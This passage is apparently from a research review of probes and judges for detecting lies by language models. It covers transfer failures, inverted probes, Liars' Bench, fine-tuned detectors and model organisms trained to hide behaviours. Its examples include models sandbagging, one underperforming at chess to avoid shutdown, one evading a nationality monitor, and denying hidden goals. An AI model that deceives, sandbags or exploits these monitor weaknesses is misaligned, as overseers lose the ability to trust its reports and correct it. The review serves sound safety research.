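In August 2026, an independent researcher tested how well probes transfer between Apollo's datasets. The researcher first recalculated nine published AUROCs from Apollo's released scores and got exactly the same values. For the main experiment, the researcher ran Apollo's released responses through five Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researcher trained separate probes on the role-play, insider trading and sandbagging datasets, then tested each probe on all three.

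| Training and test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, held-out examples | 0.88–0.91 (model averages) |
| Different datasets | 0.468 (mean of 30 tests) |
| Trained on role-play, tested on sandbagging | 0.157–0.273 (five models) |

The five tests of probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging lower the overall mean. The other 25 cross-dataset tests average 0.52, or roughly chance. Most of these probes therefore seem to have learned little that carried over to other datasets, while the role-play probes learned something that was reversed on sandbagging. Sampling noise can't explain the reversal, because the standard errors for those five tests were at most 0.016.

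Multiplying an inverted probe's scores by −1 would raise its AUROC on sandbagging to between 0.73 and 0.84, but this doesn't solve the problem in practice. A researcher would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign needs flipping, and could use them to train a new probe instead. Probes trained on sandbagging examples scored at least 0.99. Flipping the sign would also invert the probe's scores on role-play, where the original worked, so a monitor used on both kinds of response would need some other way to identify each kind before choosing a sign.

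### How much the transfer test shows

The experiment tests a different claim from Apollo's. Its probes were trained on the deception scenarios, while the Apollo probe was trained on instruction pairs. A direction that works on one scenario doesn't necessarily work on another, at least in these five models. This result doesn't show that the Apollo probe fails on the 70-billion-parameter model.

The text was also off-policy for all five models, because the larger model had written it. A small model processing another model's evasive answer may not represent it as its own deception. The answer formats differ too, since role-play responses are free dialogue and sandbagging responses are structured multiple-choice answers. Averaging over a whole response therefore covers very different material in the two datasets, and in sandbagging it includes reasoning that Apollo's released settings left out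 of the score.

For the same transfer on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the August test found 0.157, whereas Yoo and Skapars' ordinary probe scored 0.606. Yoo and Skapars took activations from the middle of the model rather than from about a quarter of the way through, rescaled them differently, and used different numbers of honest and deceptive examples. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered, but the inversion is evidently not a fixed property of the model.

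A follow-up to the August test found that scores also depended on which tokens the probe averaged. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a probe that averaged the whole response scored 0.221 on sandbagging, and a separately trained probe that averaged only the last four tokens scored 0.577. The researcher then replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence giving the same answer, which raised the first score to 0.428 and lowered the second to 0.385. The replacement also removed the original reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether format or content caused these changes. The results do suggest that studies are hard to compare unless their probes average the same tokens.

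The follow-up also revealed a problem with the sandbagging data that affects Apollo's original test. The questions come from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Of the 912 responses in the follow-up, only 21 deceptive ones answer MMLU questions and only 29 honest ones answer WMDP questions. A score based only on which test a question came from therefore separates deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC of 0.946.

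The Apollo probe never trained on these questions, so it can't have learned this shortcut from them. But its direction could respond to dangerous subject matter, perhaps because a model associates deceptive characters with other kinds of wrongdoing. The follow-up doesn't establish whether it does. Until someone compares honest and deceptive answers to the same kind of question, the high AUROC on sandbagging is weaker evidence of deception detection than the one on insider trading.

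### False alarms on fiction and harmless role-play

A probe can rank responses well within these scenarios and still flag text that few people would call deceptive. Parrack and colleagues tested instruction-pair probes in 2025 and confirmed that they rely partly on spurious correlations. Natarajan and colleagues, describing that work, write that the probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play, which suggests they may be separating factual from creative writing.

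Natarajan and colleagues also cite Levy's 2024 analysis of classifiers built with an earlier version of the method. The classifiers caught most deceptive text but also flagged a lot of innocent text. Levy's results suggested that the classifiers were better described as distinguishing factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

This failure is unsurprising because, in the contrast data, the deceptive persona appears only in the positive examples and no fiction is labelled honest. A direction that distinguishes sincere statements from make-believe could therefore separate the training data about as well as a direction for deception.

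Calibrating on Alpaca won't reveal the problem if users write much more fiction than Alpaca contains. Suppose a probe flags 1% of ordinary chat and 20% of fiction. If 5% of a chatbot's traffic is fiction, the overall false-positive rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%, and more than half of the false alarms come from fiction.

Whether a flag on role-play is a mistake depends on what the monitor is for. Apollo labels a character's lies as deceptive in its role-play set. Von Klinski and colleagues go further and count a flat-earther character's claims as lies, even though the character believes them, because the user sees the same false content either way. Natarajan and colleagues expect AI companies to want probes that distinguish worrying behaviour from harmless role-play. These aims are all reasonable but require different labels for the same text, and the instruction pairs don't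 determine which labels are right.

### What survives of the original claim

Two checks support the AUROCs as measures of how well the probe ranked Apollo's test responses. The recalculation from released scores confirms the arithmetic. Cooney and colleagues provide stronger support because they re-implemented the method and reproduced the reported recall when they used the faulty threshold.

Cooney and colleagues built a test set that covers other prompted lies. It has about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, produced with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that induce lying for a range of reasons. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction-pair probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 with its threshold set correctly on Alpaca. Since accuracy on the honest answers can't exceed 100%, the probe must have caught at least about two-thirds of the lies, which is similar to the corrected recall on role-play.

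The researchers chose the probe's layer and classifier type using similar data with different prompts and questions, so the test is not entirely independent of the probe's design. A prompt also determined every label, so the probe may have been detecting the prompt instead of the lie. The same method performed close to chance on lies that models had learned through training.

Across 31 models, balanced accuracy tended to rise with general capability, which somewhat supports the idea that the small models in the transfer test were at a disadvantage. But parameter count is a poor guide to accuracy. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.64 on Qwen3-4B and 0.89 on the newer Qwen3.5-4B, which was higher than its score on Llama-3.3-70B.

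Some of the Apollo probe's weaknesses on Llama-3.3-70B also come from its training pairs. Apollo trained another probe on simple scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie or tell the truth. On the same-prompt role-play test by von Klinski and colleagues, a replica of that probe scored 0.819, while the instruction-pair probe scored 0.438.

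## Transfer from one kind of lie to another

Different training pairs fixed some of the Apollo probe's failures, so a single pair or a mixture of training data might work for every kind of lie. Researchers have tested dozens of instruction pairs, pooled several kinds of lie, and fine-tuned whole models as detectors. Most of the resulting detectors did well on the kinds of lie they were trained on and much worse on others.

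### Which lies get past a standard probe

Kretschmar and three colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to compare detectors across kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all written by the four open models under study. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the same model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, list the scores of the benchmark's instruction-pair probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

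| Dataset | The lie | What leads to it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model claims something false about itself, such as being human | The prompt tells it to convince the user | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | It misjudges a simple factual statement | The system prompt tells it to deceive | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | It hides its use of inside information | The scenario encourages it | 0.93 |
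| Gender secret | It denies knowing the user's gender | Fine-tuning | 0.45 |
| Harm-pressure choice | It picks a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | A harmful context, without an instruction to lie | 0.41 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | It denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | A harmful context, without an instruction to lie | 0.12 |

The probe does well when the prompt asks for or encourages the lie, but no better than chance when it doesn't. We would expect the same from a probe trained to detect instructions to deceive.

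*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports the same split within a single dataset. Its test data mixed lies that the model was instructed to tell with spontaneous lies, told without an added instruction. On this data, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. They separated the instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but at the threshold in use they flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger. Training the probes on the model's own responses instead of existing text didn't help.

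The score of 0.12 on denied knowledge is well below chance and needs a separate explanation. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found similar results on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, where five kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at two depths. They conclude that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge as the reverse of an ordinary fabrication.

A simpler explanation may be that the probe gives low scores to modest wording, such as "I do not know the answer", whether or not the statement is true. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A detector that did nothing but rank denials below all other replies would have an AUROC of 0.084, close to the probe's 0.12.

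Wording also makes success on this dataset hard to interpret. A probe trained on the benchmark itself reached 0.97, but just checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence. An instruction-pair probe at layer 40 scored 0.779, while 97.5% of random directions scored below about 0.733. The activations seem to contain something beyond the wording, but it could be the subject matter, because the lies and honest replies answered different questions.

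Changing the layer didn't produce a probe that worked on everything. A probe built the same way at layer 40 ranked denied knowledge well, at 0.936, but scored only 0.338 on insider trading, where the layer-20 probe had reached 0.93. Even on denied knowledge, it flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat.

### Matching the instruction pair to the lie

Natarajan and colleagues tried to improve the training data by changing the instructions. Across their 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instruction pair explained about 71% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. The instruction pair's share was almost the same on Llama 3.3 70B.

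The researchers take this as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but it is equally consistent with the probes detecting some other difference between the two instructions.

They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 57 instruction pairs. Sixteen pairs target types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, such as concealment, bluffing and white lies. The concealment pair contrasts being transparent about the basis for a claim with hiding how one knows it or leaving out relevant context. Seven control pairs cover behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. The other 34 rephrase the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. The test data were ten datasets of Gemma's own responses, including three from Liars' Bench and five from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs.

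| Probe | Mean AUROC over the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, selected on held-out examples from three datasets | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, selected on the test results | 0.797 |

Even the matched probes fell a long way short of the near-perfect scores of probes trained directly on each dataset.

The gains from matching were uneven. On MASK questions about well-known facts, the default probe was inverted, with a score of 0.374, and a pair about giving the convenient answer under pressure raised the score to 0.697. On sandbagging, a concealment pair raised the score from 0.518 to 0.657. On the convincing game, the default probe already scored 0.984, and the best matched probe added 0.001.

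### Why 0.797 is an upper bound

Natarajan and colleagues got the matched figure by scoring the type-specific probes on each dataset and reporting the highest result. The figure is therefore the best that choosing among these probes could have achieved on these datasets. A company choosing a monitor before deployment couldn't select a probe this way, because it wouldn't yet have labelled examples of the lies it was going to meet. It would have to guess which probe to use, and would sometimes guess wrong.

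Chance also inflates the figure. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70 and the test set contains 100 lies and 100 honest responses. Each measured score has a standard error of about 0.037. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 16 scores would average about 0.765, even though no probe is better than the others. In a real test, every probe scores the same responses, so the errors are correlated and the bias is probably smaller.

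Luck can't explain the whole gain. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked the probes again on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of the splits, against 6.25% by chance. But this test uses labelled lies from the target dataset, and anyone with enough of those could train a probe on them directly, which worked far better.

A fairer test of matching uses only the name of the deception type. The researchers created a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types by prompting the model either to use that type of deception or to avoid it, in wording that differed from the training instructions. The matched probe beat the default probe on 12 of the 16 datasets. It ranked among the top three on eight datasets, compared with about three expected if the probes were interchangeable.

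This is some evidence that matching can work in advance. However, a prompt again determined which responses were deceptive, so the test data resemble the training data in the way that matters most. Many probes also did well on some of the datasets, including those for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, so part of what the matched probes detect is evidently not specific to one type of deception.

The best single probe, at 0.721, is also a poor proxy for a universal detector. It was trained on one instruction pair, and the researchers selected it using examples from AI Liar, the convincing game and instructed deception, all of which use prompts that give a reason or an instruction to lie. Anyone seriously trying to build a universal detector would train it on many kinds of lie together.

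### Fine-tuning a model on the lies themselves

Instruction-pair probes have two obvious limitations. They are linear, and they train on statements that the model didn't write. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues removed both limitations. Instead of training probes, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The work used lies that open models had told in 12 settings.

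The researchers collected lies by asking a model the same question twice, first neutrally and then under pressure. One model, acting as a family's publicist, denied a relative's criminal conviction. Another, told that it would be shut down if its chess rating rose too high, chose a poor move. In a third setting, a model picked an answer because it was marked with a star, then gave an unrelated justification. A judge model checked the labels and changed about a quarter of them, so some doubt remains about which responses were lies.

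The detectors were fine-tuned on half the types of lie, with about 5,000 examples per training set. Fine-tuning raised average AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types, but only to 0.70–0.75 on the other half, barely better than prompting the model to judge the transcript. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training didn't close the gap between the two halves.

This result makes two explanations for poor transfer less convincing. Fine-tuning can change the computation inside the model, so the detectors were not limited to a weighted sum of existing activations. They were also trained on real model responses, so off-policy training text can't be the only problem. More likely, each type of lie has its own easy cues, and once a detector has learned them, training does little to make it learn anything else.

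The pattern of transfer supports this. Training on cases where a model pretended it couldn't handle text-based art helped with cases where a model pretended to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

The experiment provides less evidence about probes. A more flexible detector has more ways to learn a misleading cue, so a linear probe trained on the same lies might transfer better or worse. Hopkins and colleagues didn't test one, and they note that methods based on internal representations might do better.

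### Does more varied training data help?

Combining more datasets didn't improve the fine-tuned detectors on new types of lie. Moustafa and colleagues got a similar result with linear probes. They trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and tested them on four Liars' Bench datasets. The mixture wasn't the best training set for any of the four. They didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, and none of the three training types closely resembles the test lies, so this is fairly weak evidence.

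The results of Ying and colleagues look more favourable. Their joint probe worked even on a dataset in which the prompt asks for a dishonest person's statements, so that true statements violate the user's expectations and count as lies. Probes trained only on ordinary truths scored about 0.55 on it. But the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie, whereas the detectors of Hopkins and colleagues were tested on kinds absent from their training data.

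Al Zami and colleagues used six datasets, five from Liars' Bench and one of ordinary instruction pairs. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five of the datasets and tested them on the sixth. Pooling clearly helped in this experiment, with the pooled probes averaging 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. With denied knowledge excluded, the averages were 0.915 and 0.758.

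These results may differ from those of Hopkins and colleagues because the test lies were not equally new to the probes. In four of the five remaining datasets, a prompt instructs or encourages the model to lie, so a probe tested on one of them had usually trained on three others that shared this feature. The settings in the fine-tuning study probably had less in common. Adding datasets should help when one of them resembles the new lie, but there is less reason to expect it to help otherwise. Much larger and more varied collections may include a similar lie more often, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that its probes detect sabotage effectively.

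### Five inverted probes and a judge that reads the text

The research group EleutherAI compared probes with text-based detectors in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection competition with entries from 19 teams. The organisers used three families of open models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, some fine-tuned to lie in particular styles. In one track, detectors could read the transcript, question the suspect model and consult a smaller trusted model. In the other, they could also use the suspect model's activations.

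EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes, mostly difference-of-means directions. A typical probe looked promising on the development data, then fell to chance or inverted on the competition's validation data. After the competition, the team tested its five remaining probes on a broad collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but showed a statistically significant inversion on at least one.

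Chance is unlikely to be the main explanation for the inversions, because these probes did extremely well elsewhere and large inversions also turned up on Liars' Bench and on Apollo's sandbagging data. One inversion per probe would not be very surprising by itself, since a probe that had learned nothing would show a significant inversion on an average of 0.7 of the collection's 28 datasets if tested at the usual 5% level.

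A small language model that read the text did most of the work in EleutherAI's final entry. It worked through each transcript in three stages:

1. With the suspect's reply hidden, the judge answered the user's question from its own knowledge.
2. It rewrote the suspect's reply as a plain list of factual claims.
3. It decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive, once with each order of the two options, to cancel any preference for the option listed first.

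This method reached a mean AUROC of 0.926 on the validation data, and the version with access to the model's internals reached 0.945. That version also asked the suspect model to assess its own transcript, and it used a linear probe only when the transcript contained tool use and the judge found no factual claims to check. The probe can therefore account for only part of the small improvement. The organisers' baseline probe averaged 0.644, and its scores on one dataset ranged from 0.475 to 0.950 depending on the model.

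The judge succeeded partly because many of the lies in the competition were false statements of fact, such as the claim that Panama City is a country, which a judge can recognise without knowing anything about the suspect's internal state. EleutherAI expects this to work less well when the suspect knows more than the judge, or when an agent misleads by omission, without making a clearly false claim.

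In a further experiment, EleutherAI showed how much a judge can infer from its own knowledge. It took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know. The reply was false for the first 60 and true for the rest. Three judges distinguished the false replies from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, although the wording was identical. A judge's own ability to answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges apparently assumed that Gemma knew roughly what they knew.

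A judge was the strongest detector overall on Liars' Bench, but it couldn't detect when models falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. Although the standard probe gets these denials backwards, probes remain attractive here because the evidence of lying may exist only in the activations.

### One universal detector or several targeted ones?

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception they fear and build a probe for each. Moustafa and colleagues also favour specialised probes, with another component to select among them. EleutherAI proposes combining a broad probe that catches most lies with narrow ones that detect features such as a short reply or a factual error.

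The case for targeted probes is strongest when a developer can describe the situation in advance. A company that tests its models for dangerous capabilities knows what the tests look like and may worry mainly about sandbagging. It can produce labelled examples, train a probe on them and ignore how the probe handles white lies. Probes usually perform very well on held-out examples from the same dataset, so the remaining risk is that real sandbagging differs from the examples.

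A targeted probe can also reflect a decision about what counts as deception. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, but it answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because it broke with the role, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not.

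The main argument for a universal detector is that the most dangerous lie may be one that nobody anticipated. A targeted probe requires someone to specify the type of lie beforehand, but a model that deceives for its own reasons may tell other types. Ying and colleagues' joint probe shows that one direction can classify very different lies. Al Zami and colleagues' pooled probes show that this ability partly transfers to datasets left out of training.

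Al Zami and colleagues also extended Mahadik and Skapars's character-based method to larger models, using a single direction and no labelled lies. The direction averaged 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B and beat probes trained on single datasets on three of four models, but it averaged 0.453 on the fourth, Qwen2.5-72B. Even on Llama, it caught only 47% of lies when the threshold was set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers. The method is promising for ranking responses across several kinds of lie, but it isn't yet a dependable monitor.

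Running every targeted probe at once would avoid having to guess the type of lie, but it would increase false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest responses and their errors are independent, together they flag about 15%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06%, which would lower its recall. Probes that make the same mistakes would produce fewer false alarms in total, but they would also add little coverage. For example, the scores from six of Natarajan and colleagues' type-specific probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of about 0.85.

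A system that automatically chooses a probe for each response has to identify the kind of lie from the transcript or the activations, and detect when a lie fits none of the available probes. Sorting lies into the categories people use may not help much with this, since surface similarity predicted transfer better than categories did in the fine-tuning study.

Nor is there a good way yet to predict transfer without examples of the new lie. Ying and colleagues predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) with a similarity measure that weights two probe directions by the covariance of the test data:

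similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ is the probe being transferred, w₂ is a probe trained on the new kind of lie, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This correlation helps explain why a probe failed, but computing it requires w₂, and anyone who has w₂ already has a probe for the new kind of lie.

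For a known threat with good labelled examples, the evidence favours a targeted probe. For unknown kinds of lies, pooled training looks better, but its advantage may depend on how closely the new lie resembles one in the pool. None of these studies compared the two approaches directly by training both on the same lies, leaving one type out of training, and holding the total false-positive rate equal.

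## Lies trained into a model, and whether the test labels are true

In most tests so far, a prompt told or encouraged the model to lie. Safety researchers worry more about a model that learned in training to conceal something and does so without such a prompt. They can imitate this by fine-tuning a model to hide something, but labels that mark its statements as lies are hard to trust, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe the claim, or may produce those words whenever someone asks about the sky, without any belief involved. The output is the same in each case, so a lie detector that gives a low score may have missed a lie or may be correct.

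### The case against existing labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to show that a deception detector works. Their concern is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. The argument has four steps:

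1. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.
2. Those labels depend on what the model believes and what it is trying to do, as well as on what it writes.
3. Existing tests leave beliefs and aims unclear. A false statement could be a reflex, part of a role, or something that the prompt has led the model to believe.
4. Scores on these tests therefore don't establish how well a detector would catch strategic deception.

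Here, a model "believes" a claim to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps predict its behaviour.

The first problem in step 3 is that deception can occur without a plan. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think, and would stop if the opponent could see the cards. To tell the two kinds of deception apart, researchers have to vary what the target of the deception knows and check whether the behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is more like the opossum than the poker player.

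A harder case is a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this or only picked up a habit of wording.

Role-play causes the second problem. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent whose facility has had a security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze. MASK would label this response dishonest, although it looks more like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, most of the models rated most kinds of MASK prompt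 much less plausible than prompts from real applications. This doesn't show that a model treats the scene as fiction while responding to the original prompt, since the question itself suggests that the scene may be unrealistic. A similar uncertainty affects Apollo's insider trading test, which casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha.

The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. In the MASK scenarios, Gemini nearly always identified itself as Gemini again when told to stop role-playing. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore have been sincere. Smith and colleagues modelled the experiment on the convincing game in Liars' Bench, where the standard probe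 had a perfect AUROC. If the models in that dataset also came to believe what the prompt said about them, the probe was detecting something other than lying.

The first two steps of the argument are hard to dispute. The third is an empirical claim, and much of the new evidence for it comes from Google's own models, so it may apply more to some tests than to others. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, and conclude only that nobody can currently demonstrate it.

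### Replies to the argument

Many researchers respond by leaving intent out of the definition. Liars' Bench, Cooney and colleagues, and *Telling FIBS* all try to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Researchers then don't need to distinguish a plan from other motives, and such statements are much easier to collect. Smith and colleagues consider the approach promising but point out that it still depends on what the model believes. A wrong answer can be a reflex, and a prompt can change the model's beliefs.

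*Telling FIBS* responds by stating what counts as evidence of belief. A model believes a statement if any of three conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool.
- The model asserts the statement reliably once researchers remove the pressure to deny it.
- The model did well on training data that it could fit only by treating the statement as true.

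Under the first condition, anyone can label a falsehood from the transcript alone, so the researchers built their training data mainly from such cases. The third condition is the most open to challenge. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues in which fine-tuning on documents that asserted a false fact sometimes failed to implant the belief, especially when the fact was implausible.

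Cooney and colleagues reply that the required evidence depends on how people will use the detector. If it only has to help auditors find harmful behaviour, researchers can label examples by what the model did, and a detector that responds to general misbehaviour is still useful. But if a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal, the test needs labels for what the model believes, and the objections apply fully.

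Role-play also seems less of a problem when the model can act, because a model that sabotages a real system while playing a character does the same damage as one with a settled plan. Smith and colleagues themselves favour more work on agents, partly because an agent's actions can contradict its assertions, which gives evidence of belief that conversation lacks.

Hopkins and colleagues, whose judge model revised about a quarter of their labels, use the argument to explain why their fine-tuned detectors transferred so badly. If a prompt changes the model's belief, a detector trained on the resulting labels learns to recognise a change of context. They also suggest that when a model justifies an answer it chose because of a star, it may have no access to the real cause. The explanation would then be false without being a lie, so training could not teach the model to recognise it as one.

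### How researchers check what a model believes

The simplest way to check a label is to ask the model the question neutrally first. In one test from *Telling FIBS*, the researchers kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer all ten times. They then told the model that the answer key marked a different option as correct, and kept responses in which it argued for that option without mentioning the key.

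In one transcript, Qwen3.5-397B had always chosen option C for a question about prehistory. After seeing an answer key that marked D, it noted in its reasoning that C was a strong candidate, then decided to accept D "as true for the purpose of the exercise". It isn't obvious that its argument for D was a lie, even though it had first answered C. The researchers therefore tested a different statement. They asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key and inserted the reply "Yes", which is false whatever the model now thinks of D.

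A second check uses the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write before replying. If a model writes in its reasoning that the user is female, then denies knowing the user's gender in its reply, the reply is probably correctly labelled as a lie. But this check leaves out lies that the model doesn't put into words in its reasoning, so a detector that recognises only verbalised deception could look like a general lie detector. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning can also teach a model to write about a belief that doesn't affect its behaviour.

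The third check uses held-out tasks that depend on the belief but don't ask about it. Cooney and colleagues asked models to translate into French a user's sentence about going to a bakery. French grammar requires "allée" if the speaker is a woman and "allé" if the speaker is a man, so the translation shows which gender the model assumes. This is probably the best of the three checks for a fine-tuned model, because training a model to deny knowing the user's gender wouldn't by itself teach it to choose the feminine form.

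All of these checks are circular in the same way, a problem that Smith and colleagues raised and Cooney and colleagues develop. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore include only lies that at least one of their methods detects, and the most dangerous lies may be the ones that every method misses. Verification also favours any detector that uses the same evidence. For example, a judge that reads the chain of thought will do well on lies that researchers selected by reading the chain of thought.

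### Doubts about earlier model organisms

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The developers of three families had checked only that the behaviour appeared. The developers of one sandbagging family said their models probably don't think of themselves as sandbagging.

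Many of these organisms are fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without fine-tuning. It falsely confessed on 4 of 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives, such as by agreeing that it had a goal it wasn't meant to disclose. On questions about four specific hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, it confessed 18–20% of the time. Two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. A confession from a Llama-based organism is therefore weak evidence that training gave it a hidden goal.

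They also examined a Liars' Bench dataset in which Llama chooses wrong answers to hazardous questions. The standard probe scored 0.41 on it, which is below chance. A model without safety refusals disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. It's unclear how many of the lie labels are wrong, because a model that believes a wrong answer still lies when it gives a different one. But even if every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would score about 0.77, so wrong labels at these rates can't by themselves explain the probe's score.

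### Thirteen organisms with verified beliefs

To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained their own model organisms from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The seven hidden behaviours are assuming the user is a woman, assuming the user is a man, inventing citations on AI safety, deflecting requests that could increase animal suffering, praising the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically, promoting itself over other models, and underperforming on mathematics in English. One of the 14 organisms didn't lie consistently enough, which left 13.

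1. Write a system prompt that describes the behaviour and tells the model to deny it when asked.
2. Generate about 2,000 questions, some that should trigger the behaviour and some that shouldn't, and mix in ordinary trivia.
3. Run the original model on them with the system prompt in place.
4. Have another model make small edits for consistency, and discard responses whose reasoning shows no clear sign of the belief.
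5. Remove the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the responses.

On held-out tasks such as the bakery translation, the new gender organisms used the intended gender 60% of the time on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The Liars' Bench organism trained to assume a male user did so 49% of the time, and an older organism trained to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time. The new organisms needn't reach 100%, because some tasks have acceptable answers that don't depend on gender. On 94% of held-out maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

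This is better evidence of belief than there was for earlier organisms, but the reasoning raises a doubt. In an example printed in *Telling FIBS*, the organism that invents citations is asked whether anyone has caught it giving fake references. It reasons that "the context specifically says" to deny this, as if the removed system prompt were still there. It may be following a remembered instruction instead of hiding something it believes about itself. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their organisms probably resemble prompted models in some ways, and that lies arising elsewhere in training could look different inside the model.

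The test includes questions about each organism's hidden behaviour and about behaviours it doesn't have. A gender organism lies when it denies knowing the user's gender but is honest when it denies knowing the user's hair colour. EleutherAI's judge could check many of the competition's lies against general knowledge, but that doesn't help to distinguish these two denials, which can be almost identical.

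### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared the Apollo probe with three other detectors:

- The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activation at the answer to a follow-up question, "did you lie in the last message?" Its training examples include models that lied and then confessed as well as models that lied and then denied it, so a "no" can accompany either a lie or an honest answer.
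- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and uses the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no".
- A judge model reads the conversation, including the chain of thought but not the system prompt.

On prompted lies, the tendency to do better on more capable models held for all four detectors. Across the 31 models, which have 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71. The organisms produced much lower scores for every detector except the judge:

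| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These figures are medians. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, but selecting the lies by their reasoning gave it an advantage.

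The Apollo probe still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer three times out of four, but its threshold hardly separated the two groups. Its balanced accuracy was 0.52, which means it flagged lies at a rate only 4 percentage points higher than honest answers.

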